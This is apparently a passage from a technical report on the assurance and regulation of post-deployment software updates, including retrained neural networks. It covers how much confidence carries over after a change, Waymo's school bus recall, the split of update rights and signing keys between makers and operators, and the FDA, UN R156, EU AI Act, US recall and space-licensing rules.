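|---|---|---|
| One constant, all other bytes identical | Timing, memory use, tests that don't involve the constant | Tests on both sides of the old and new values |
| One function | Tests of code that shares no data or timing with it | Tests of the function and everything that depends on it, and some whole missions |
| New compiler or library | Requirements and test scenarios | All tests of the finished program |
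| Retrained network of the same size | Running time, tests of the guard and the surrounding code | All tests of the network's behaviour, and whole missions |

The team can check the list with a paired test, which runs the old and new releases through the same simulated missions, with the same random inputs, and compares their commands. The orbiter's patch should change the commands only when the picture memory is nearly full, so a difference in any other run needs an explanation. If 3,000 random missions show no unexpected difference, the 3/n rule puts the share of missions with such a difference below 0.1 per cent, to the extent that the simulator is accurate.

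### How much confidence survives

Suppose a team is 95 per cent sure that its old release fails in fewer than one mission in 1,000. Its doubt is 5 per cent. It judges that a patch has a 1 per cent chance of reaching behaviour that the old tests covered. The team can keep relying on the old bound if the bound was right and the patch stays clear of that behaviour, which has a probability of

0.95 × 0.99 = 0.9405

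The doubt has risen to about 6 per cent. If the patch has a 10 per cent chance of changing behaviour that was already tested, confidence is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, and the doubt is 14.5 per cent.

This calculation assumes the two doubts are independent. If they aren't, the total could be as high as their sum, 6 or 15 per cent. It is pessimistic because it assumes that any patch affecting tested behaviour breaks the bound. It also leaves out whatever the patch was meant to change, which needs its own tests.

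One careful patch reduces confidence only slightly, but the reductions accumulate. If each weekly update has a 1 per cent chance of affecting tested behaviour, then after a year the old evidence supports the bound with a probability of only 0.95 × 0.99^52, or 56 per cent. A team that updates every week therefore has to keep collecting new evidence.

Some of that evidence can come from operation. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, calculate how far a clean record can support further use of a self-driving vehicle. Their assessor begins with a probability P that the design has no dangerous fault at all. The vehicles then complete T trips without a mishap. The chance that they complete another k × T trips safely is at least the smallest value of

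(P + (1 − P) × x^(k + 1)) ÷ (P + (1 − P) × x)

where x, the chance that a faulty design would have survived the first T trips, can be anything from 0 to 1. If P is 0.9 and k is 5, the worst case comes when x is about 0.69, and the result is 94 per cent. One clean year therefore supports five more years with a risk of about 6 per cent, as long as the fleet stays the same size. If the fleet grows at a constant rate, it uses up those trips sooner, and the allowance lasts about 1.45 years.

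This argument from a clean record fails after a single mishap, because the mishap proves that the design has a fault. An update also weakens it, because the record comes from the previous version. Bishop and colleagues would let a team count the old record if the team can convincingly show that the change doesn't reduce safety, but they leave the mathematics for this case to other work.

*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation before the change* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) considers changes such as adding an independent safety monitor, after which the new version should fail dangerously only in situations where the old one also did. An assessor might be 90 per cent sure that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, however safe the old one was. In that case, even an unlimited record of safe operation by the old version can't guarantee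 more than 90 per cent confidence in the new one before it has operated.

The rest of the confidence has to come from testing the new version. If the assessor's bound for the old version is one failure in 10,000 runs and the new one has to meet one in 1,000, the formula requires 830 runs without a failure to raise confidence from 90 to 95 per cent. The assessor with a 90 per cent prior in the section on counting runs needs the same number, so even a huge record with the old version helps only about as much as a good prior.

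The phrase "however safe the old one was" matters because, without it, a long clean record for the old version can lower confidence in the new one. An assessor might believe only that new versions are usually no worse than old ones. In the worst case consistent with that belief, the exceptions are cases where the old version was excellent and the new one is poor. A long clean record makes it more likely that the old version was excellent, so these cases get more weight. In one example, confidence in the new version starts to fall after about 500 million clean trips with the old one.

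*On reliability assessment when a software based system is replaced* (2019) finds that using the belief about the old version as a cautious starting point for a better one gives results that are too optimistic, even if the new version is certainly better. Suppose the old version was equally likely to be perfect or to fail in 10 per cent of runs. The new one is perfect if the old one was, and otherwise fails in only 1 per cent. After 50 clean runs of the new version, an assessor who started from the old belief would put the chance of failure on the next run at 0.05 per cent. The correct figure is 0.38 per cent, because a 1 per cent fault is much more likely than a 10 per cent fault to stay hidden for 50 runs.

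Old evidence also loses value when the software stays the same but its surroundings change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car that moves from winter to summer driving. If an assessor is 90 per cent sure that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 clean winter scenarios are worth about 120 summer ones. The paper describes plans to extend the method to software updates. *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) covers changes to the system as well as to its use. It finds that old evidence can substantially help predict reliability after a change, especially while there is little experience with the changed system or use.

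### Why retraining costs more evidence

An engineer who patches a function can usually list the code that depends on it. No such list exists for a retrained neural network, because retraining can change almost every weight and every input passes through those weights. The chance that the change reaches tested behaviour is therefore close to 100 per cent, and the multiplication above leaves almost nothing of the old bound. Retraining only the last layer doesn't help much, because every output still goes through it.

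A retrained network can fail less often overall and still fail in scenarios that the old one handled correctly. Suppose the old network fails in 200 of 10,000 test scenarios and the retrained one fails in 150. If only 80 failures are common to both, the retrained network has 70 new ones. If those 70 include most of the test landings in deep shadow, the update is bad for a mission to the Moon's south pole.

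A team can rarely argue that a retrained network is at least as safe as the old one, whatever the old one's level of safety, because nothing in the training confines the new network's failures to situations where the old one also failed. Bishop and colleagues warn that repairs to a machine-learning system may make its failure rate rise and fall without lasting improvement, though they say the same of very complex conventional software.

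After a network is retrained, earlier test results for the rest of the system are more likely to remain valid than results for the network itself. A new network of the same size does the same number of calculations, so it should take about as long to run. If a guard kept the vehicle safe in simulation whatever the old network commanded, it should do so with the new one. This is a strong practical reason to put a guard around a network that the team expects to retrain.

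### A fix for school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus flashing its red lights and stay stopped until the lights go off. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped but then drove on too early. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, traces this to an update.

Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. With the new predictions, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and move the car to clear the path. The feature had not caused this before the release. Waymo doesn't say whether the change involved retraining a network, or which tests it repeated before the release. A list of features that used the predictions would have included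 this one, and a useful regression test would have kept the simulated car waiting at the bus for a minute or more.

Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and on the 30th Waymo decided to release a fix ahead of its normal schedule. It updated the cars in stages from 5 to 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first case. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

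In early December, Waymo said it thought its fixes were sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). But by late January, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 23 incidents of Waymo vehicles illegally passing school buses, some of them after the recall (Education Week, 2026).

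At least one of the later cases had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US accident investigators, describes a Waymo car that stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. A patch that stops the car from taking blocked traffic into account can't correct a wrong answer from a person. As in the San Francisco blackout, the remote staff were part of the system, so a full retest of the fix would have needed to include them.

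In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the software fix was adequate and what caused the later school bus incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is not public and that the query is not a finding against Waymo. It also reports Waymo's statement that the company has had no citations since March.

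The fix did not end the problem, but it may have helped even if most of the incidents came after it. The faulty release was on the road for about two months before the fix was complete, and the period since then is much longer. If there had been 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the next ten, most would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had fallen by 70 per cent. Waymo's figure is also hard to interpret, because a car can pass a bus without being cited and few school buses run in summer. To judge the fix, NHTSA needs to know how many times Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus before and after it, and what caused each failure.

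## Who may authorise a change after launch

Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses. Waymo had written the software, operated the cars and could send them a new version, so it began updating them six days after deciding to. With spacecraft, different companies often hold these roles. One may have the update rights, meaning the legal authority to change the software, while another controls the technical means of doing it.

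### Five parties with a claim

Suppose a company builds a satellite that inspects other satellites and uses a neural network to avoid hitting them. An operator buys the satellite, gets a licence from its government, insures it and sells inspections to customers. The satellite then comes within 3 metres of its target instead of the planned 20, and the operator wants the network retrained.

The maker knows the software best and won't want its warranty to cover changes made by someone else. The operator loses its satellite if the update goes wrong. A customer that has already accepted the test results may want to keep the current version until it finishes its inspection. The insurer set its price for a particular design, and satellite policies commonly require the owner to report material changes in the risk. The government may have to pay if the satellite damages another country's property.

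A contract can settle most questions about who may authorise a change before launch. It might let the operator change settings within their tested ranges, require the maker's approval for new code, and require two weeks' notice to the insurer. It also has to name one person who can decide alone in an emergency. Boeing uploaded Starliner's corrected valve map about three hours before landing, and waiting for five organisations to agree could have used up that time.

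### Keys and source code

The contract might give the operator the right to update the network while the maker keeps the signing key. The operator could then retrain the network and upload the new version, but the boot program wouldn't start it without the maker's signature. A court might order the maker to sign, but that could take months. If the operator alone controls the radio link, it can block updates too, because the maker has no way to upload them.

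The companies can share control by requiring more than one signature. Suppose each key has a 5 per cent chance of being unavailable when the team needs it and a 1 per cent chance of falling into an intruder's hands, all independently:

| Signatures required | Chance that nobody can authorise a fix | Chance that an intruder can sign |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 5% | 1% |
| Both of two keys | 9.75% | 0.01% |
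| Any two of three keys | 0.73% | 0.03% |

If an independent agent holds the third key, neither company can block a fix that the other two key holders support. But if the maker goes bankrupt and stops paying the agent, both of their keys may become unavailable together.

The boot program usually can't be changed after launch, so the team has to decide beforehand which keys it will accept. If it accepts only the maker's key, a later owner needs that secret key and can't be sure that nobody kept a copy. A spare key, or a secure way to replace keys, avoids this.

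An operator with the key but no source code can change settings and, with great effort, patch the program byte by byte. To retrain a network properly, the operator also needs the training data, the simulator and the program that scored the training runs. With the weights alone, it could keep training the network on new examples but would struggle to check whether the network had become worse at avoiding other obstacles.

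### When the maker fails or is sold

Fisker, an American maker of electric cars, went bankrupt in June 2024 and agreed to sell about 3,000 cars to American Lease, a New York leasing company. Months later, American Lease learned that Fisker might be unable to move the cars' data to a server outside Fisker's control. American Lease would then have owned the cars but been unable to support their software. The two companies later agreed on access to the source code and online services.

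Operators can protect themselves with escrow, in which an independent agent holds a copy of the source code and gives it to them if the maker goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. Someone should check that the copy is complete by rebuilding the software from it. In the United States, bankruptcy law generally lets a company keep using software it has licensed even if the bankrupt maker cancels the contract. But the maker no longer has to fix the software, and its engineers may have left.

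If the maker is sold, its new owner may drop support for an old satellite or compete with its operator. If the buyer is foreign, export controls may prevent it from receiving the code without a government's permission. An operator can ask for a clause that releases the keys and code if control of the maker changes.

### Medical devices: approving changes in advance

A company that has full technical control over updates may still need a regulator's approval to make them. In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally has to apply again to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since late 2022, the law has let the FDA approve some of these changes in advance, as part of a predetermined change control plan.

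The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the changes, how the maker will develop, test and release them, and how they will affect the device. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The maker can then make each covered change without a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025), but changes outside the plan may still need one.

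A plan for a powered wheelchair that avoids obstacles might allow the maker to retrain its detection network on new images from the same cameras, provided the new network detects at least 99 per cent of 5,000 test obstacles overall and at least 98 per cent in each kind of lighting. If the network misses the 98 per cent target in bright sunlight, the maker can't use the plan to release it, whatever its overall detection rate.

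The current guidance dates from August 2025 and replaced a final version from December 2024. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, found that the December version hardly altered the draft's approach to which changes a plan may cover. The December version mainly widened the scope from machine learning to AI-enabled software in general.

### Road vehicles: auditing the update process

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) took effect in January 2021, and the EU has applied it to all new cars since July 2024. It builds on type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle design before the maker sells it. The authority also audits how the maker prepares, records and delivers updates. The resulting certificate is valid for up to three years, according to Intecs Solutions (2021).

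According to itemis, the maker has to assess whether each update, including any installed in a workshop, affects the vehicle's approval. If it does, the maker needs an extension or a new approval. A new song list for the radio wouldn't need one, but a change to how hard the car brakes for a pedestrian probably would.

Inspectors can identify the approved software by a number that the maker assigns to each regulated function, as UL Solutions describes. The number for emergency braking, which falls under Regulation 152, is the R152SWIN. The number changes when an update leads to an extended or new approval. It does not change when the maker judges an update irrelevant, so the system depends on the maker's judgement, which the authority may not check until the next audit.

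Approval of a design also doesn't automatically cover cars that people have already bought. In slides for the carmaker Stellantis, Zastrow (2021) noted that national registration laws apply to those cars, and asked governments to harmonise these laws so that makers could send updates that affect approval. Countries also disagree about each other's audits, and several opposed automatic recognition of foreign certificates, according to GlobalAutoRegs. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) records that in May 2026 a UN working group was still discussing the continued validity of approvals and how the rules should apply to separately approved components.

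### The EU AI Act: substantial modification

Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when someone substantially modifies a high-risk AI system. In this assessment, the provider or an outside body checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if it was not foreseen in the original assessment and either affects compliance with those requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.

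For systems that continue to learn in operation, the same article exempts changes that the provider fixed in advance and documented in the original assessment. The definition of a substantial modification also leaves out planned changes, which has much the same effect for a locked network that engineers retrain on the ground. A provider could therefore plan retraining much as it would for the FDA, but a statement that it will "improve the network over time" is unlikely to be enough.

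Under Article 25, anyone else who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. An operator that retrains the network on its own can therefore take on the maker's legal duties, including the new assessment, without having the maker's test records.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a regulation that took effect on 27 July. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into certain regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Most systems already on the market by then will come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. An owner may therefore have a reason to delay a major improvement, even one that would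 make the system safer.

Article 43 does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own approval systems. A space probe's navigation is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

### US road safety: fixing first and reporting promptly

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so they generally don't need government approval to change the software. But if a maker decides that a defect poses an unreasonable risk to safety, it has to tell NHTSA within five working days, notify owners and fix the cars free of charge. This counts as a recall even if the maker sends the fix wirelessly.

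In 2021, after a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles, Tesla updated its driver-assistance software to detect their lights better. It did not file a recall, and NHTSA wrote to ask why. The agency held that a remote update that reduces an unreasonable safety risk needs a recall notice like any other remedy. Otherwise a company could remove a defect without owners or investigators learning that it had existed.

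The maker can release a fix before NHTSA has judged it. In Waymo's school bus recall, the update reached every car within weeks, but a year later NHTSA was still investigating whether it was adequate.

### One near miss under four sets of rules

Suppose an obstacle-avoidance network fails to recognise a glass barrier in low sunlight, and the vehicle stops only because a passenger presses a button. The operator wants to retrain the network on pictures of glass. This example treats the vehicle as a wheelchair under the FDA's rules, a car under the two sets of road rules, and a high-risk product under the AI Act, whose duties for such products are assumed to have started.

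| Rules | Approval before release | If the operator retrains the network alone |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | None if the approved plan covers the retraining and its tests pass; otherwise probably a new application | It may take on the maker's duties |
| UN Regulation 156 | An extension or new approval if the retraining affects an approved function | The car may no longer match its approval |
| EU AI Act | None if the original assessment covered the retraining; otherwise a new assessment if it affects compliance | It becomes the provider if the modification is substantial |
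| US recall law | None, but the maker must report a safety defect | The maker still has to recall other cars with the defect |

The cause of the near miss determines whether an FDA plan would help. If the cameras captured the barrier's faint reflections and the network failed to detect them, retraining on more images might be enough, and the example plan allows that. If the cameras could not capture the glass, the vehicle needs another kind of sensor, and the maker has to apply again unless the plan already included that sensor.

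Under Regulation 156, expecting to retrain the network makes little difference, because the maker can't get the retraining itself approved in advance. It can, however, plan the administration early. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* describes a note on interpreting the amended regulation that requires identification numbers for every approval the maker assesses when it updates registered cars, unless it plans no updates for that function.

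Under all four sets of rules, the operator can usually act before the new network is ready, by keeping the vehicle away from glass barriers or slowing it down when the sun is low.

### Launch and re-entry licences

US launch and re-entry licences have a rule much like the one for type approval. eCFR's *Terms and Conditions of a Vehicle Operator License* requires a company to apply to the FAA for a modification if a statement in its application matters to public safety and is no longer accurate. Changes that count include those to the trajectory, the landing site and any safety-critical system or procedure. The FAA can revoke the licence if the company operates outside the statements in its application.

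The FAA doesn't need to modify the licence for every mission, even though a new boundary file for a rocket's self-destruct system affects public safety. The company uses methods the agency has already approved and normally submits the results 30 days before flight. After that, it can change them only through a process approved in the licence. This resembles an FDA plan, except that the approved process has to produce safe boundaries for each new flight rather than improve one product.

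The timing would be harder for a re-entry capsule in orbit. A company might find an error like Starliner's valve map only hours before landing, and correcting it could alter a safety-critical system described in the application. The FAA can approve another way of requesting modifications if the company asks for one when it applies for the licence, so a company that expects to update a capsule in orbit should do so.

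The FAA's licence rules would not require AstroForge to apply for approval to retrain Solo while Autonomy-1 was in orbit. The FCC would have a say only if the change affected the spacecraft's transmissions or its disposal plan.

### What the Outer Space Treaty implies

The Outer Space Treaty makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space and requires them to supervise it continually. The treaty doesn't mention software, but a government that stopped supervising at launch would miss an update that turned a camera satellite into one that approaches other spacecraft. A government can meet its duty by requiring companies to report changes like this, without approving every patch.

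A country can remain liable for a space object after it stops supervising the operator. Under the treaty and the 1972 Liability Convention, a country that launches an object, pays for its launch or provides the launch site is liable for the damage it causes. For damage on the ground, the country is liable even if nobody was at fault. Suppose an American company launches a satellite from Florida and sells it to a foreign company, which uploads faulty disposal software. If debris then falls on a house in a third country, the United States may have to pay, although it no longer supervises the operator. France addresses this by requiring authorisation before an operator transfers control of a space object. A government that approves such a transfer should also ask who will receive the signing keys.

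### The proposed EU Space Act

The European Commission proposed an EU Space Act in June 2025. The version published by the Council of the EU would require operators to get authorisation for their activities, but its chapters on authorisation contain no general duty to seek approval for a software update. Only operators of EU-owned spacecraft would have to report unforeseen events that might require a change to their authorisation.

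The proposal deals more directly with who can send commands. Operators would have to maintain "effective technical control", meaning that a spacecraft executes only commands from authorised sources, in the right order and at the right time. They would also have to authenticate the link between the control centre and the spacecraft, and keep the keys for recovering from an incident available through duplicate equipment or escrow. These rules would help keep intruders out, but an operator with full control of commands could still be unable to install a fix if the maker withheld its software signing key.

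A constellation could get one authorisation for all its satellites if they were identical, did the same tasks in the same way and launched together. The article doesn't make clear whether "identical" includes the software, which would matter to an operator like Lynk that can try a release on a few satellites first.

The proposed EU Space Act is still changing. According to E+H's *EU Space Act vs NIS2*, a compromise text of March 2026 moved many of the proposal's security duties, including secure development and maintenance, into NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity law. Detailed requirements would follow in a later act. De Selding's *EU Council, as expected, sends proposed EU Space Act back* reports that the Council judged the law not ready for adoption on 29 May. The European Parliament's industry committee backed its own position in November, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back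 EU ‘Space Act’ as orbital congestion doubles in three years* (2026). SatNews' *EU Governments Reject Third Rewrite of Proposed EU Space Act* (2026) reports that governments then rejected a third rewrite. The original proposal would have applied generally from January 2030, according to VdA.

Other EU laws may affect spacecraft software sooner. Taylor Wessing's *Securing the final frontier* describes how the Cyber Resilience Act applies to products ranging from satellite components to ground software. From December 2027, makers of covered products will have to provide security updates during a stated support period, which gives an operator a claim on the maker even if the contract between them doesn't mention updates.

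### Advance approval or a review of each change

Advance approval shortens the time a known fault stays in service, while case-by-case review gives an outsider the chance to catch a bad fix. A rough calculation shows when each is better.

Suppose a fault causes one accident every 200 days across a fleet, and a review takes 90 days, the FDA's target for its most common type of application. An average of 0.45 accidents will happen while the company waits for the review. Suppose also that 5 per cent of fixes are bad, that a bad fix causes four accidents before the company withdraws it, and that reviewers catch half of the bad fixes. The review then prevents an average of 0.05 × 4 × 0.5, or 0.1 accidents. It prevents more accidents than the delay allows only if it takes less than 20 days.

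Waiting for the review becomes the better choice if the operator can restrict the fleet in the meantime. If keeping the vehicles away from glass barriers prevents 90 per cent of the accidents, the 90-day wait leads to only 0.045 accidents, less than half the number the review prevents. The inspection satellite could back away from its target and wait for months, though it would lose business. A lander on its way down can't wait, so any fix for it needs approval before the descent.

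Advance approval also relies on the maker to predict what will need changing. A plan written before the near miss may not include a test with a glass barrier, so a retrained network could pass every planned test and still fail to recognise such a barrier. The plan can reduce this problem by requiring the maker to add each serious incident to the tests before the next release.

Small permitted losses can also add up. If a plan lets the detection rate for obstacles in deep shadow fall by up to half a percentage point with each version, the rate could fall five points over ten releases without breaching the plan. The maker should therefore compare each version with the one the regulator originally approved.

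A regulator that reviews each change may also miss these problems, because it often relies on the maker's own tests and because many minor applications leave less time for the serious ones. Advance approval is easiest to defend when a separately tested guard limits what the network can do and the operator can quickly restore the old version. Changes to the guard, the boot program or the list of accepted keys deserve a separate review, because a mistake there could remove the protection that justifies advance approval.
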